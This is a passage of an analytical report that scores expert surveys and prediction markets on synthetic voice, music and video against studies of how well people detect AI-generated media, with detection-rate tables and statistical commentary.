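Respondents in 2023 thus expected machines to imitate Taylor Swift before they mastered a set of Atari games that a DeepMind system had mastered more than three years earlier. The wording of the Atari task changed slightly between surveys, but not enough to explain this. The 2019 respondents had also predicted too late a date for Atari. Their median was 2024, but DeepMind published its result about six months after they answered.

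In the AI Impacts survey, someone who answers in probabilities and believes a machine can already do the task has to say "100% within ten years". Someone who is sure it will take eight years has to give the same answer, so no analysis can tell the two apart. The curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's answers also starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the published median always falls in the future, even if most respondents think a machine can already do the task.

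Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested other parts of the procedure on the 2023 data. The fitted curve has two adjustable numbers but must fit three answers from each person, so it sometimes matches two and misses the third badly. He found that this makes little difference once the curves are combined, and that the form of the question matters much more. For the automation of retail sales, the median answer among people who gave probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who gave years expected it sooner. Adamczewski therefore recommends reporting at least two points on the curve instead of one median year. For the voice task in 2019, those could be a 10% chance by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2029, which convey the researchers' uncertainty better than "2022" does.

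These features of the method can explain why a finished task gets a date a year or two ahead, but not why it ranks behind sixteen or more unfinished ones. A more likely cause is that respondents knew little about fields outside their own. As in 2016, AI Impacts assigned the tasks regardless of specialism, and the typical respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey. Companies were building many of the leading speech systems, but people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who didn't respond.

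The forecasts did well when Zhang and colleagues compared the number of milestones met by January 2022 with the number the forecasts implied. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, and two were met. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one was met. By this measure the forecasters were slightly too optimistic, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the count includes only milestones that somebody had publicly tested. Zhang and colleagues suspected that machines could already write a good school essay, answer simple factual questions and pass for a voice actor. If so, the forecast dates were too late.

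The complaint is therefore a good reason to distrust these surveys as a guide to what machines can do now. It is a weaker reason to distrust the median forecast of 2025 for voice, which respondents gave in 2016, when machines plainly couldn't do the task yet and most of the necessary technology didn't exist.

### Blind tests by developers

Whether AI could already do the voice task when AI Impacts asked about it in 2022 depends on which test one accepts. Developers of speech systems usually ask listeners to rate how natural a clip sounds from 1 to 5, without telling them whether a person or a machine produced it, and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. In December 2017, only eighteen months after the 2016 survey, Google researchers reported that their system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings.

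In May 2022, a month before AI Impacts opened its second survey, Microsoft researchers tested a speech system called NaturalSpeech. Listeners heard machine and human versions of the same sentence and rated which was better and by how much. The human versions scored 0.01 points better on average, a difference well within chance. The researchers concluded that the system had reached human quality on the recordings they used, in which one woman reads from non-fiction books.

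A researcher who knew of this result could reasonably have answered the voice question with "zero years". But these tests measure preference, not detection. A listener might notice that one version is a little too smooth and the other has an audible breath, yet like them equally. The scores would then match even if the listener could have picked out the machine every time. Single sentences are also the easiest material. Listeners who hear one sentence at a time can't judge whether a voice keeps a character consistent over many pages, stresses the right word in a joke, or makes one line sound like an answer to another, all of which a voice actor has to do.

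### The expert listener and the person on the phone

The survey's voice task differs from the usual fraud or hoax call in almost every respect that affects detection. An expert listener, such as a sound engineer or someone who casts voice actors, would presumably use good headphones, replay the recording and know which faults to listen for. A person answering the phone hears the voice once, while thinking about what the caller wants, and has no warning that it might be fake, as with the people who received the cloned Biden message in 2024. A traditional phone line also carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the fine detail that can reveal synthesis errors.

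The comparison voice differs too. The survey's standard was a professional performer, but a machine impersonating a relative or a manager needs to sound like an ordinary person, and ordinary people mumble, hesitate and speak in flat tones.

Experiments with ordinary listeners can therefore provide evidence that a system falls short of the survey's threshold, but they can't show that it has met it. An expert can almost certainly tell a machine from a person if the public can, and might still be able to when the public can't. For the risk of deception, ordinary listeners matter more than experts, because fraudsters need to fool the person on the phone.

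### What listeners can tell

Mai and colleagues, whose experiment with paired clips is described earlier, tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. They generated fakes with an openly available text-to-speech system trained on many recordings of one speaker in each language, and compared them with real recordings of the same speaker. Listeners caught 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand helped only slightly, and the language made no difference. The system failed the best-system test by a clear margin, but better systems existed by the time the results came out in 2023, so the experiment shows only that this one system had not fooled people.

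Commercial voice clones did better. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned real speakers' voices with a service from ElevenLabs. When listeners heard a clone and a real recording of the same person, they judged the two to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real or machine-made, they identified about 60% of the clones.

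Without a false alarm rate, the 60% can't show how close the clones came to passing the best-system test. The result is better evidence about whether a clone sounds like a particular person. A victim who knows the speaker's voice may take a good clone for the speaker, and few people in ordinary life ask whether a voice is a machine's.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether synthetic voices could seem more human than real ones, as StyleGAN2's faces had. The study compared human voices with clones of particular people and with generated voices that weren't modelled on anyone. The table converts the results into the measures used elsewhere in this report.

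| Voices | Judged human | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62% | | 38% | |
| Clones of particular people | 58% | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
| Invented by a model | 41% | 59% | 38% | 0.53 |

Listeners called the clones fake only four percentage points more often than they called human voices fake, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. That is as close to passing the best-system test as an experiment of ordinary size can show, and none of the six image generators that Tan and colleagues tested in 2026 came as close. For short clips and ordinary listeners, cloned voices can reasonably be said to have met the test by 2025. They had not gone past it, since listeners didn't judge clones human more often than they judged real voices human.

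Voices invented by a model were much easier to spot than cloned ones. This may be because a clone inherits its accent, rhythm and recording quality from a recording of a real person, while an invented voice has to get all of these right without a real voice to copy. So technology from the same year could come close to passing as human or clearly fail, depending on whether it was used to clone a voice or invent one. This matters for forecasts because people who imagined "AI voices" in 2016 were probably thinking of invented ones.

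Cloning has also become much easier. In 2020 a leading company needed about five minutes of speech to make a convincing clone. Ten seconds can now be enough, according to AIP Publishing, which publishes the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. A traditional synthetic voice such as Siri's required an actor to spend hours in a recording booth. The publisher was describing a study by researchers at University College London and the University of Roehampton, in which listeners understood voice clones more easily than human speakers against background noise. The study didn't test whether listeners could tell that the voices were cloned. But the result suggests that a bad phone line wouldn't make a clone hard to follow, and that an unusually clear voice on a noisy line could even be a clue that it is a clone.

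Radio provides something closer to the unwarned test. Radio Ink's *Study* describes research in which some listeners heard and rated an AI voice and others a human one. The only significant difference in the ratings was that 33% of those who heard the human called the voice funny, compared with 26% of those who heard the AI. Some people in the human group seem to have wondered whether their voice was artificial, and felt vindicated when they learned that it wasn't. As with developers' scores, similar ratings don't prove that nobody noticed, but they do suggest that listeners who noticed didn't much mind. Asked directly how a station's use of AI voices would affect their feelings about it, 47% said it would make no difference, 33% said they would feel less favourable and 21% more favourable.

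Typical output still lags behind the best. In July 2026, Askable Labs, part of a company that uses audio to collect data, published an English-language benchmark of AI voices. MediaPost's *AI Robotic Voices Shut Down Humans* reports that a robotic sound was still the most common complaint, and that emotion and tone best predicted which voices people preferred. The company ran the study in house and measured preference, not detection rates. Still, the complaints suggest that some systems on the market in 2026 would fail the typical-output test.

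These studies fit the 2016 forecast for voice surprisingly well. The respondents' median was 2025, and in that year ordinary listeners could hardly tell the best clones from people. But none of the experiments used expert listeners, and none compared a machine with a professional actor performing a long passage. On a strict reading of the survey's wording, the task is therefore still unproven, but if a single neutral sentence is enough, Microsoft had arguably done it by 2022. The survey asked when the task would be feasible, which tends to favour the earlier date.

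### Songs

In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos announced that 97% of people could not tell AI-generated music from human music. They had surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries and played them three tracks, two fully AI-generated and one made by people.

Only 3% of the participants passed, which seems to mean that they labelled all three tracks correctly. If so, they did worse than random guessing, which would produce a pass rate of 12.5%, perhaps because a particular track misled most of them or because some chose not to guess. If people had the same chance of being right on every track, a 3% pass rate would mean that they were right about 31% of the time. The survey is good evidence that people can mistake AI music for human music, but three tracks are too few to show how often they do, since a single unusual human recording could have produced most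 of the failures.

The Deezer survey also does not match the question that AI researchers had answered, which specified a particular artist and experienced listeners. Deezer and Ipsos asked the general public whether a track was AI-generated, without naming an artist whose style it had to match. A pleasant, anonymous pop song could pass that test, but a song meant to pass for Taylor Swift's has to convince fans who know her large catalogue by heart.

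That comparison probably makes the machine's task much harder. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one by a human and one made by users of the music generator Suno, and asked which was the AI's. People were more reliable when the two songs were similar, presumably because unrelated songs differ in genre, tempo and instruments, which distracts from the signs of machine production. Listeners who explained their choices mostly mentioned the vocals and technical flaws. Someone comparing a fake Taylor Swift song with real ones would have an easier task, with similar music to compare and a very familiar voice to check.

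The best-known imitation of particular artists, "Heart on My Sleeve", falls short for a different reason. A person wrote the song and used software only to change the voices. An anonymous producer released it in April 2023 in the cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and it spread widely before streaming services removed it. The voices were already convincing to many casual listeners six months before AI Impacts asked researchers about the whole task.

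Machines can make complete songs that ordinary people accept as human, and they can imitate a famous singer's voice. Neither the Deezer survey nor the Suno experiment shows a machine doing both at once well enough to deceive experienced listeners. The forecast dates for the song task, a median of 2027 in the 2016 survey and 2028 in the 2023 survey, are both still ahead. A fair test would need little more than an unreleased song by a well-known artist, several machine imitations of that artist, and a panel of listeners who know the artist's work.

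## Video: prediction markets and detection studies, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Meta and Google demonstrated systems that turned a written description into a few seconds of video. Until then forgers had mostly altered real footage, as with the face swaps in Hao Li's forecasts. The start-up Runway released its Gen-2 video model to the public in early 2023. A year later generated clips were still choppy and pixelated, according to Runway's *The Turing Reel* (2026). OpenAI showed much more convincing clips from its Sora model in February 2024, and in May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which also generated matching sound. Manifold users bet on when such video would pass for real, but the best experimental evidence dates only from late 2025 onwards.

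In the early systems, an image model drew a few key frames and other networks then filled in the frames between them, as Sarfraz, Karim and Kim explain in *Synthetic Realities* (2025). Newer systems compress the whole clip into a much smaller set of numbers (192-fold in Lightricks' LTX-Video) and remove noise from all of it together, so that every moment can influence every other. This makes it easier to keep a speaker's earrings or a dog's markings the same throughout.

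Users can give such a model text alone or a still picture to start from. Starting from a picture is called image-to-video generation, and the picture is often a frame of real footage. The model can then copy the face, lighting and camera grain from that frame, and has to generate only the motion.

### Bets on animal footage

On Manifold, users bet play money on Yes or No, and the price of Yes serves as the crowd's probability. Whoever creates a question writes the resolution criteria and decides the outcome. A user called Jacy wrote unusually detailed criteria for *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?*. The AI had to produce video "indistinguishable from a 5-second clip" of a single animal in action, such as a whale jumping or a cheetah making a sharp turn. Standing and walking did not count. The AI also had to generate the video from text, show most of the animal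 and produce new footage instead of copying its training data. A company could meet the criteria with a few hand-picked clips, because Jacy wanted to know what a model could do, not how often it succeeded.

Jacy also defined an AI clip as "indistinguishable" if fewer than 10% of "casual, attentive viewers" would suspect it in a YouTube compilation of 20 clips, all presented as real. Viewers get no warning, and the test covers only the best available clips. The 10% limit is strict because people sometimes doubt real footage too. In the 2024 experiment with presidential speeches, people who weren't warned voiced suspicion about 6% of the real videos. If real animal clips attract similar doubt, an AI clip could attract only slightly more and still pass.

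Soon after OpenAI showed Sora, the price of Yes on Manifold was 93%. Jacy, who would judge the question, thought that too high and wrote that none of the Sora clips qualified. In one clip, golden retriever puppies barely moved and snow partly hid them, and in another, a dalmatian only walked. The price had fallen to 66% by September 2024 and was still 48% in mid-December. A new system was unlikely to appear in the last two weeks, so a price that high probably reflected doubt about how Jacy would judge the existing clips. The question resolved No on 31 December 2024.

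Jacy then asked the same question with a deadline one year later, in Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?*. By the end of 2025 Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 were available, and a trader posted links to more than twenty Sora clips. Jacy looked at some of these and at several other videos, and rejected them for different reasons:

- A dalmatian on an obstacle course put its legs through solid objects.
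- A wildlife film made with Veo 3.1 consisted almost entirely of walking.
- A jumping whale appeared for less than five seconds, and its fins looked stiff.
- A mountain goat moved like a rag doll when a leopard landed on it.

A snake crossing a desert came closest, but Jacy found the clip too short and the movement too simple. The question resolved No on 30 January 2026, although some traders thought it should have resolved Yes.

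Nobody ran the compilation test. Jacy inspected the clips knowing that they were generated, and strictly enforced the five-second minimum. The test as written concerned casual viewers who believed the footage was real, and the snake might well have fooled nine out of ten of them. The No resolution is therefore good evidence that generated animals still made visible mistakes, but weaker evidence that ordinary viewers would have noticed them. Jacy could fairly reply that the question's stated purpose was to find out whether a model understands how animals move, and a leg passing through a fence is directly relevant to that.

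### Bets on people, calls and films

Isaac King's Manifold question *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?* resolves Yes if he can find no method of analysing a finished video, by eye or by software, that misses fewer than 15% of fakes and wrongly rejects fewer than 15% of real videos. The fakes can show invented people or replace at least the face and hair of a real person. They must last under a minute, show people doing or saying normal things, and take no more than five minutes and $1,000 of computing to make. King also wants slightly odd requests to work, such as a person saying "wobble" four times with both arms held straight out.

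Error rates of 15% in both directions correspond to a d' of about 2.07. Ordinary viewers do far worse than that on short clips of people talking, so the outcome depends mainly on software. The market price was 68% in March 2026. One trader found it hard to imagine that the remaining gap would not close within four years, given how much of the world's capital was going into the technology. King replied that most of that money goes into fooling people, since fakes that beat detection software are useful mainly for fraud and cyberwarfare. The trader answered that fakes that fool people will probably fool software too.

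The next table lists these questions and three others from Manifold. The middle column shows the price of Yes on the dates for which copies of the pages exist.

| Question | Price of Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic animal movement before 2025 | 93% soon after Sora (early 2024); 66% in September 2024; 48% in mid-December 2024 | No, 31 December 2024 |
| Convincing video call with a synthetic avatar before July 2025 | 23% in late May 2025 | No, 3 July 2025 |
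| Realistic animal movement before 2026 | | No, 30 January 2026 |
| Full high-quality film from a prompt by early 2028 | 26% in April 2026 | Open |
| Photo and video "AI detection" meaningfully exists in December 2028 | 31% in December 2025 | Open |
| Indistinguishable fast deepfakes of people before 2030 | 68% in March 2026 | Open |

Manifold's *Will I have a convincing video call* set a low bar for realism. It required a conversation of more than five minutes with a fully synthetic character that was "somewhat lifelike (even if not perfect)", had decent lip-syncing and replied about as fast as a person. Forecasters doubted this would happen, and the question resolved No five weeks later. Since the picture could have visible flaws, the likelier obstacles were response speed and keeping the sound and picture in sync for that long.

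Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, wrote in Fortune (2025) that deepfakes had improved in 2025 far more than many experts had expected, and that they would move towards real-time synthesis in 2026. The University at Buffalo (2026) republished the essay in January. Lyu gave no threshold for success, so nobody can score the forecast strictly. He also described the synthetic people of 2025 as nearly indistinguishable from real ones, a claim that can be tested against the experiments.

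Scott Alexander's film question on Manifold, *Will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*, has attracted about 4,400 traders, far more than the others. It requires something like a two-hour crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars, comparable to a big-budget studio film. The film doesn't have to fool anyone, so the question measures length and quality more than deception. In May 2025 one trader commented that Veo 3's eight-second clips were good but still recognizable as AI, and that a film would need clips a thousand times longer.

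Manifold traders gave *Will photo/video "AI detection" meaningfully exist in December 2028?* a 31% chance of resolving Yes. A detector that catches more than half of generated photos and videos would be enough, and the criteria put no limit on false alarms. Read literally, a program that labelled everything fake would pass. Traders gave a 32% chance that King's much stricter standard, errors below 15% in both directions, would be met a year later. The two markets cover somewhat different material, and the prices date from different months, but the easier condition should still have had a clearly higher price. Neither figure is precise, because one question had only 27 traders and the other 70.

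### First tests of Veo 3 and Sora 2

Sarfraz and colleagues compared three ways of making fake clips: generating video from text with Veo 3, animating a still picture with LTX-Video, and extending real footage beyond the edges of its frame (outpainting) with Alibaba's Wan VACE. Five designers made several versions of each fake clip and kept the best. 87 people judged 36 muted clips of 8 to 12 seconds, half of them real, and could replay each as often as they liked.

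In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues ran a larger test with 973 US adults, reported in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026). They generated everyday scenes with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, screened them for realism, and matched each with real footage on the same topic. Each participant judged 18 muted, looping clips. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), Shi, Jiang and colleagues tested 40 people on five-second clips without identifiable people in them, such as a lit match entering a glass of water. The researchers generated the AI clips by giving Veo 3.1 a frame of the real video and a description of what happened in it.

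The table gives d' as calculated from the two rates, except for Xue and colleagues, who report the average for their participants.

| Study | How the clips were made | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Text to video, Veo 3 | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Outpainting, Wan VACE | 49% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Image to video, LTX-Video | 79% | 36% | 1.16 |
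| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 62% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Shi and colleagues | Image to video, Veo 3.1 | 64% | 31% | 0.85 |

Veo 3 came close to passing the best-system test in the first of these studies, but that result depends on only six hand-picked clips. Responses varied greatly with the subject of the clip. People called about half of the real nature clips AI-generated, perhaps because stock footage of landscapes often looks too perfect, but they caught only 32% of the outpainted historical scenes. On average, people answered "AI" for about 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones, or slightly under half of all clips, which doesn't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that people lean towards assuming a video is synthetic.

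In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people correctly judged 71% of the clips of physics demonstrations and 62% of those based on professional stock footage. Physics demonstrations follow strict rules, as do the fingers and shop signs that gave away earlier still images, so viewers can check them against what they know, such as how water behaves. Of the 40 participants, 36 scored above 50%.

Among Xue and colleagues' participants, the lowest-scoring quarter judged 45% of the clips correctly and the highest-scoring quarter 82%. Part of this gap is luck, because the test had only 18 clips. Neither group predicted its score well. Before the test, the bottom quarter expected to get 59% right and the top quarter 64%. People who were overconfident in their answers were also somewhat more willing to share the clips they thought were human-made. The study can't show that overconfidence causes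 sharing, because people gave their judgment, certainty and willingness to share for each clip together.

*Seeing is no longer Believing* (Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by students at Maastricht University, produced the lowest score. It showed people 20 muted clips, with the fakes made by Google's Veo and an OpenAI model. Participants were right 52.4% of the time, a d' of about 0.12 if half the clips were fake and viewers didn't favor either answer. Accuracy ranged from 48.2% for human faces to 61.9% for crowds, where a model has to keep many people consistent at once.

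### Runway's test of its own model

Runway published *The Turing Reel* on 22 January 2026, the same week it released the feature being tested, which let users of its Gen-4.5 model start a clip from a picture. The company had a commercial interest in the result, since a video generator sells better if people cannot recognize its output. Drew reported the test on the day of the release, in *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds*.

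Runway had an interest in the result, but it generated each fake only once, with default settings, and did not edit or replace any. It started each one from the first frame of a real clip from Filmpac, a stock footage library. This method suits the typical-output test better than the hand-picking in several academic studies, although Runway chose the real clips. Each of the 1,043 participants judged ten real and ten generated five-second clips, and could watch each for up to ten seconds.

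Participants were right 57.1% of the time. They caught 56.1% of the generated clips and called 42.0% of the real ones fake, for a d' of about 0.36. The seven-point margin over guessing is small, but luck cannot explain it across nearly 21,000 judgments, so Runway's data do not support its conclusion that the average person cannot tell generated clips from real ones.

The company's best-known figure is that more than 90% of participants could not reliably distinguish its clips from real video. To count as able to tell, a person had to get at least 15 of the 20 clips right, the lowest score that someone guessing reaches less than 5% of the time. The exact chance is

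P(15 or more) = Σ C(20, k) / 2²⁰ for k = 15 to 20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

Guessing would therefore have produced about 22 passes among 1,043 people, but 99 people passed.

The other 944 may still have had some ability, because twenty clips are too few to detect a small amount of it. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run would score at least 15 out of 20 in only about 42% of attempts. If every participant had a long-run accuracy of 57.1%, about 83 of them would have passed, close to the 99 who did. The 9.5% pass rate is therefore mostly what a short test with a high pass mark produces when nearly everyone has a little ability, and it doesn't identify a skilled minority. With 200 clips each and the same standard of evidence, about 60% of people with 57.1% accuracy would have passed.

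Accuracy also varied by subject. It was between 58% and 65% for clips of faces, hands and human actions, but only 45% to 47% for animals and architecture, even though viewers knew that some clips were fake. Eight days later Jacy's second animal question resolved No. The two results are compatible because Runway's clips began with a real frame, many kinds of movement were allowed, and the feature came out three weeks after Jacy's deadline. But the contrast shows that satisfying a viewer who has ten seconds is much easier than satisfying a judge who looks for legs passing through objects.

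### DF26: people talking to a camera

In September 2026, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues published *DF26: We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. They studied videos of one person talking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, a format that suits disinformation. They collected 271 real clips from public video collections and removed any that contained text or a second face. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote a description of each clip based on four frames, and seven generators used the same descriptions to produce 2,420 fakes. The three open-source generators also made image-to-video versions from the first frame of each real clip. The four commercial generators used text only, and the researchers left out official statements for these because of the platform's rules. Every clip lasted five seconds and had no sound.

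The viewers were volunteer students, mostly from technical universities, who completed 232 sessions. The researchers didn't record identities, but estimate from the timing of sessions that about 118 people took part. In each session a participant saw 30 clips and could replay each up to ten times. Ten clips came from DF26, ten from CelebDF++ (face swaps and animated faces), and ten from DeepSpeak v2 (lip-syncs and similar fakes). Half the clips from each source were real, but participants did not know the proportion.

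| Collection | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 1.13 |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 |

The DF26 clips were clearly harder to judge. The same people judged all three collections under the same conditions, so this is stronger evidence that fakes have improved than any comparison between separate experiments.

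DF26's participants called 52.6% of the fakes fake, and 24.0% of the real clips. Shykula and colleagues describe the detection rate as barely above chance, but it should be compared with the false alarm rate, as with Tan and colleagues' still images. The d' of 0.77 means that a typical viewer who saw a fake and a real clip together would pick out the fake about 71% of the time. Viewers in Runway's test were worse at telling fakes from real clips, and had a higher detection rate only because they called more clips fake. Adding up the answers that Shykula and colleagues list for each generator gives a detection rate of 51.1%, which would lower d' only to 0.73.

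The average also combines systems of very different quality. In the next table, d' uses the 24.0% false alarm rate for all real DF26 clips.

| Generator | Starting point | Answers | Detection rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3 (Lightricks) | Real first frame | 107 | 25.2% | 0.04 |
| Wan 2.2 (Alibaba) | Real first frame | 128 | 33.6% | 0.28 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent) | Text | 96 | 42.7% | 0.52 |
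| LTX 2.3 | Text | 97 | 45.4% | 0.59 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Real first frame | 113 | 46.0% | 0.61 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | Text | 118 | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 117 | 52.1% | 0.76 |
| Kling 3.0 (KlingAI) | Text | 118 | 58.5% | 0.92 |
| Wan 2.6 (Alibaba) | Text | 125 | 75.2% | 1.39 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 (SpaceXAI) | Text | 132 | 76.5% | 1.43 |

When LTX 2.3 started from a real frame, people called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as real ones. On these numbers, it passes the best-system test for five-second muted clips of one person talking. But the result is based on 107 answers, of which 27 were "fake". The true detection rate could plausibly be from 18% to 34%, which allows a d' from about −0.2 to 0.3. The LTX 2.3 result is also the lowest of ten, and the lowest of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. A small second test with a few hundred new answers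 could settle this.

Participants caught Grok Imagine's clips three times as often. Part of the difference may be that Grok Imagine worked from text alone, since people caught LTX 2.3 much more often when it did the same. Starting from a real first frame also made Wan 2.2's clips harder to catch, but not HunyuanVideo 1.5's. Even among the text-only systems, Grok Imagine was among the easiest to spot. This is surprising because it had the highest rating of the seven on Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, which compares how well people like different generators' clips. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest rating and was among the hardest to spot. A polished clip may be more pleasant to watch but look less like something filmed on a phone or in a small studio, much as the glossy style of Midjourney and DALL-E made their still images easier to spot.

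LTX also shows how poorly results carry over from one experiment to another. Sarfraz and colleagues had found an earlier LTX model by far the easiest of their three methods to spot, with people catching 79% of its clips. The newer version appeared in March 2026, and the researchers who tested it used it to generate a much easier kind of scene, with one speaker and a mostly still camera. It takes about three minutes per clip on one high-end graphics chip, which is within King's limit, although his question allows clips of up to a minute.

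Shykula and colleagues' software tests are also relevant to King's question. They scored programs with the AUROC, the chance that a program gives a random fake a higher fakeness score than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. Nine programs trained on the 2019 FaceForensics++ fakes did poorly, and the best scored 69.7%. But on clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real frame, three of them scored between 79.5% and 83.8% by picking up traces that people could not see.

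The researchers then retrained the best program on clips from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on generators that were not in its training data. It scored 96.8% on Grok Imagine, 95.6% on Veo 3.1 and 93.1% on Wan 2.6. In the researchers' other tests, programs that misclassified about 15% of real clips and 15% of fakes had an AUROC of about 93%, so these scores come close to King's standard. The program scored only 69.9% on Kling 3.0, and retraining it on LTX clips instead lowered the average score. A method that meets King's standard may well exist for some generators, which makes a No more plausible than viewers' scores alone would suggest. A Yes would require King's chosen fakes to defeat every available program, including any trained on similar clips.

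### Sound, longer clips and viewers without a warning

Muted five-second clips leave out much of what people could use to spot a fake. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten annotators on clips with sound that ran from about three seconds to more than twenty. The clips were ASMR videos, which feature close-ups and quiet sounds such as tapping, brushing or slicing that give some people a pleasant tingle. A convincing fake has to match each sound to the movement and the material. The annotators were right 87.5% of the time on average across four generators, and 81.25% of the time on the strongest, Veo 3.1 Fast.

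These are the highest scores for people in any of the 2025 and 2026 tests, but sound may not be the only reason. The annotators included researchers who work on video generation, and ASMR is an unusually demanding subject. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers chose between two clips, while the researchers varied whether sound and picture matched. The observers reliably identified the synthetic clip and did best when they had visual cues, so most of the evidence they used was probably in the picture. The paired format probably raised the scores too.

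Sound is less help in spotting fakes made by altering real footage. For *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), researchers collected 960 judgments of 96 clips, some of which had a changed voice, a changed face or both. People rarely called authentic clips fake, but they missed many of the altered ones. Combining ten people's answers made the verdict on each clip more consistent but did not catch the fakes that most of them had missed.

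No experiment has yet fully tested whether unwarned viewers can detect the newest fully generated video. Part of the study by Shi and colleagues comes closest. Before asking anyone to look for fakes, they had the 40 participants watch 20 clips as they would watch anything online and describe each in one sentence, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In one generated clip, a flame bursts a balloon as a rotating stick on the table turns into two. People watching normally looked mostly at the balloon, while people looking for AI spread their attention and looked more at the stick. Shi and colleagues did not ask the people watching normally whether anything seemed wrong, so the study has no detection rate for them, but people are unlikely to notice a flaw they don't look at.

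A second viewing has a similar effect. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 90 people watched each clip twice. The first time, their eyes followed whatever stood out most, and the second time they searched more deliberately. Someone who scrolls past a clip after one viewing skips that deliberate search, which is one reason to expect people to miss more fakes in a feed than in the laboratory, where most participants could replay the clips.

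Asking people whether a video has been altered can make them doubt any footage. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), people watched a video, rated how credible and likeable it was, and were then asked whether someone had digitally altered it. Some people in every group said yes, including those who had watched the unaltered version. Only an obvious visual change made people much surer that the video had been altered. Viewers liked the video less when the sound and picture were out of sync, so a flaw may put people off without making them suspect a fake.

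People may also carry such doubts from one video to the next. In *Seeing is not believing* (2026), some of the 100 participants watched clearly labelled AI-generated clips and the others watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. Those who had seen the AI clips reported more doubt about the later videos' authenticity and less confidence in their own judgment. As feeds fill with generated video, fewer viewers will watch a clip without suspicion, which could raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

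## How the forecasts score against the evidence

To score these forecasts, we need to know when synthetic media began to fool people. Individual experiments can date this to within a few years, though the date depends on the medium and the test. Reviews that pool many experiments don't provide a date because they average results for old and new fakes.

### What the pooled studies show

*As good as chance* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled more studies than any other review, combining 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Diel and colleagues searched the literature in June and October 2024 and included only high-quality fakes, counting machine-written text as well as images, sound and video.

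| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% |
| All | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% |

Diel and colleagues describe all of these averages as chance level because every interval includes 50%. The studies therefore leave guessing possible without showing that people guess. The overall interval also includes 62%, and the audio interval is consistent with listeners usually being fooled or usually catching the fake. Leaving out text and counting each result equally raises the overall average only to about 56.6%.

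Stockner and colleagues found almost the same average accuracy for still faces, 56.1%, and concluded that people do better than chance. The main difference between the two reviews is the level of certainty that the average is above 50%.

Diel and colleagues' intervals are wide because results vary between studies. If 86,155 people had each judged one item, and the true rate were the same everywhere, the average would be accurate to about a third of a percentage point. Accuracy was higher, at 65.14%, in the 15 results where people had help, such as training with feedback, advice from software or fakes with exaggerated flaws. Many of the fakes therefore still had flaws that people could learn to see.

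One of the review's figures is easy to misread. Diel and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.64 and conclude that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which is worse than guessing. The 39% is 0.64/(1 + 0.64), a conversion that works for odds but not for a ratio of two odds. If the ratio compares correct answers on fakes with correct answers on real items, then in terms of the detection rate H and the false alarm rate F it is

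odds ratio = [H/(1 − H)] × [F/(1 − F)]

This value is below 1 whenever people lean towards answering "real", however well they can tell real from fake. On that reading, the 0.64 measures only people's threshold for calling something fake.

### Why a pooled average can't date a threshold

The best-system test depends only on the most convincing generator, so a figure pooled across generators can hide a pass. If people are right 75% of the time about an old generator and 50% of the time about a new one, the average is 62.5%, even though the new generator has passed.

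Reviews also lag behind the technology. Of the 30 publications that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, 18 came out in 2022 or 2023, but many used clips from older public collections such as FaceForensics++ (2019). The review also excluded media that didn't imitate a real person, so we can't use it to determine when invented faces or fully generated scenes became convincing. Stockner and colleagues found that results varied with the year of publication, as we would expect if the fakes were changing.

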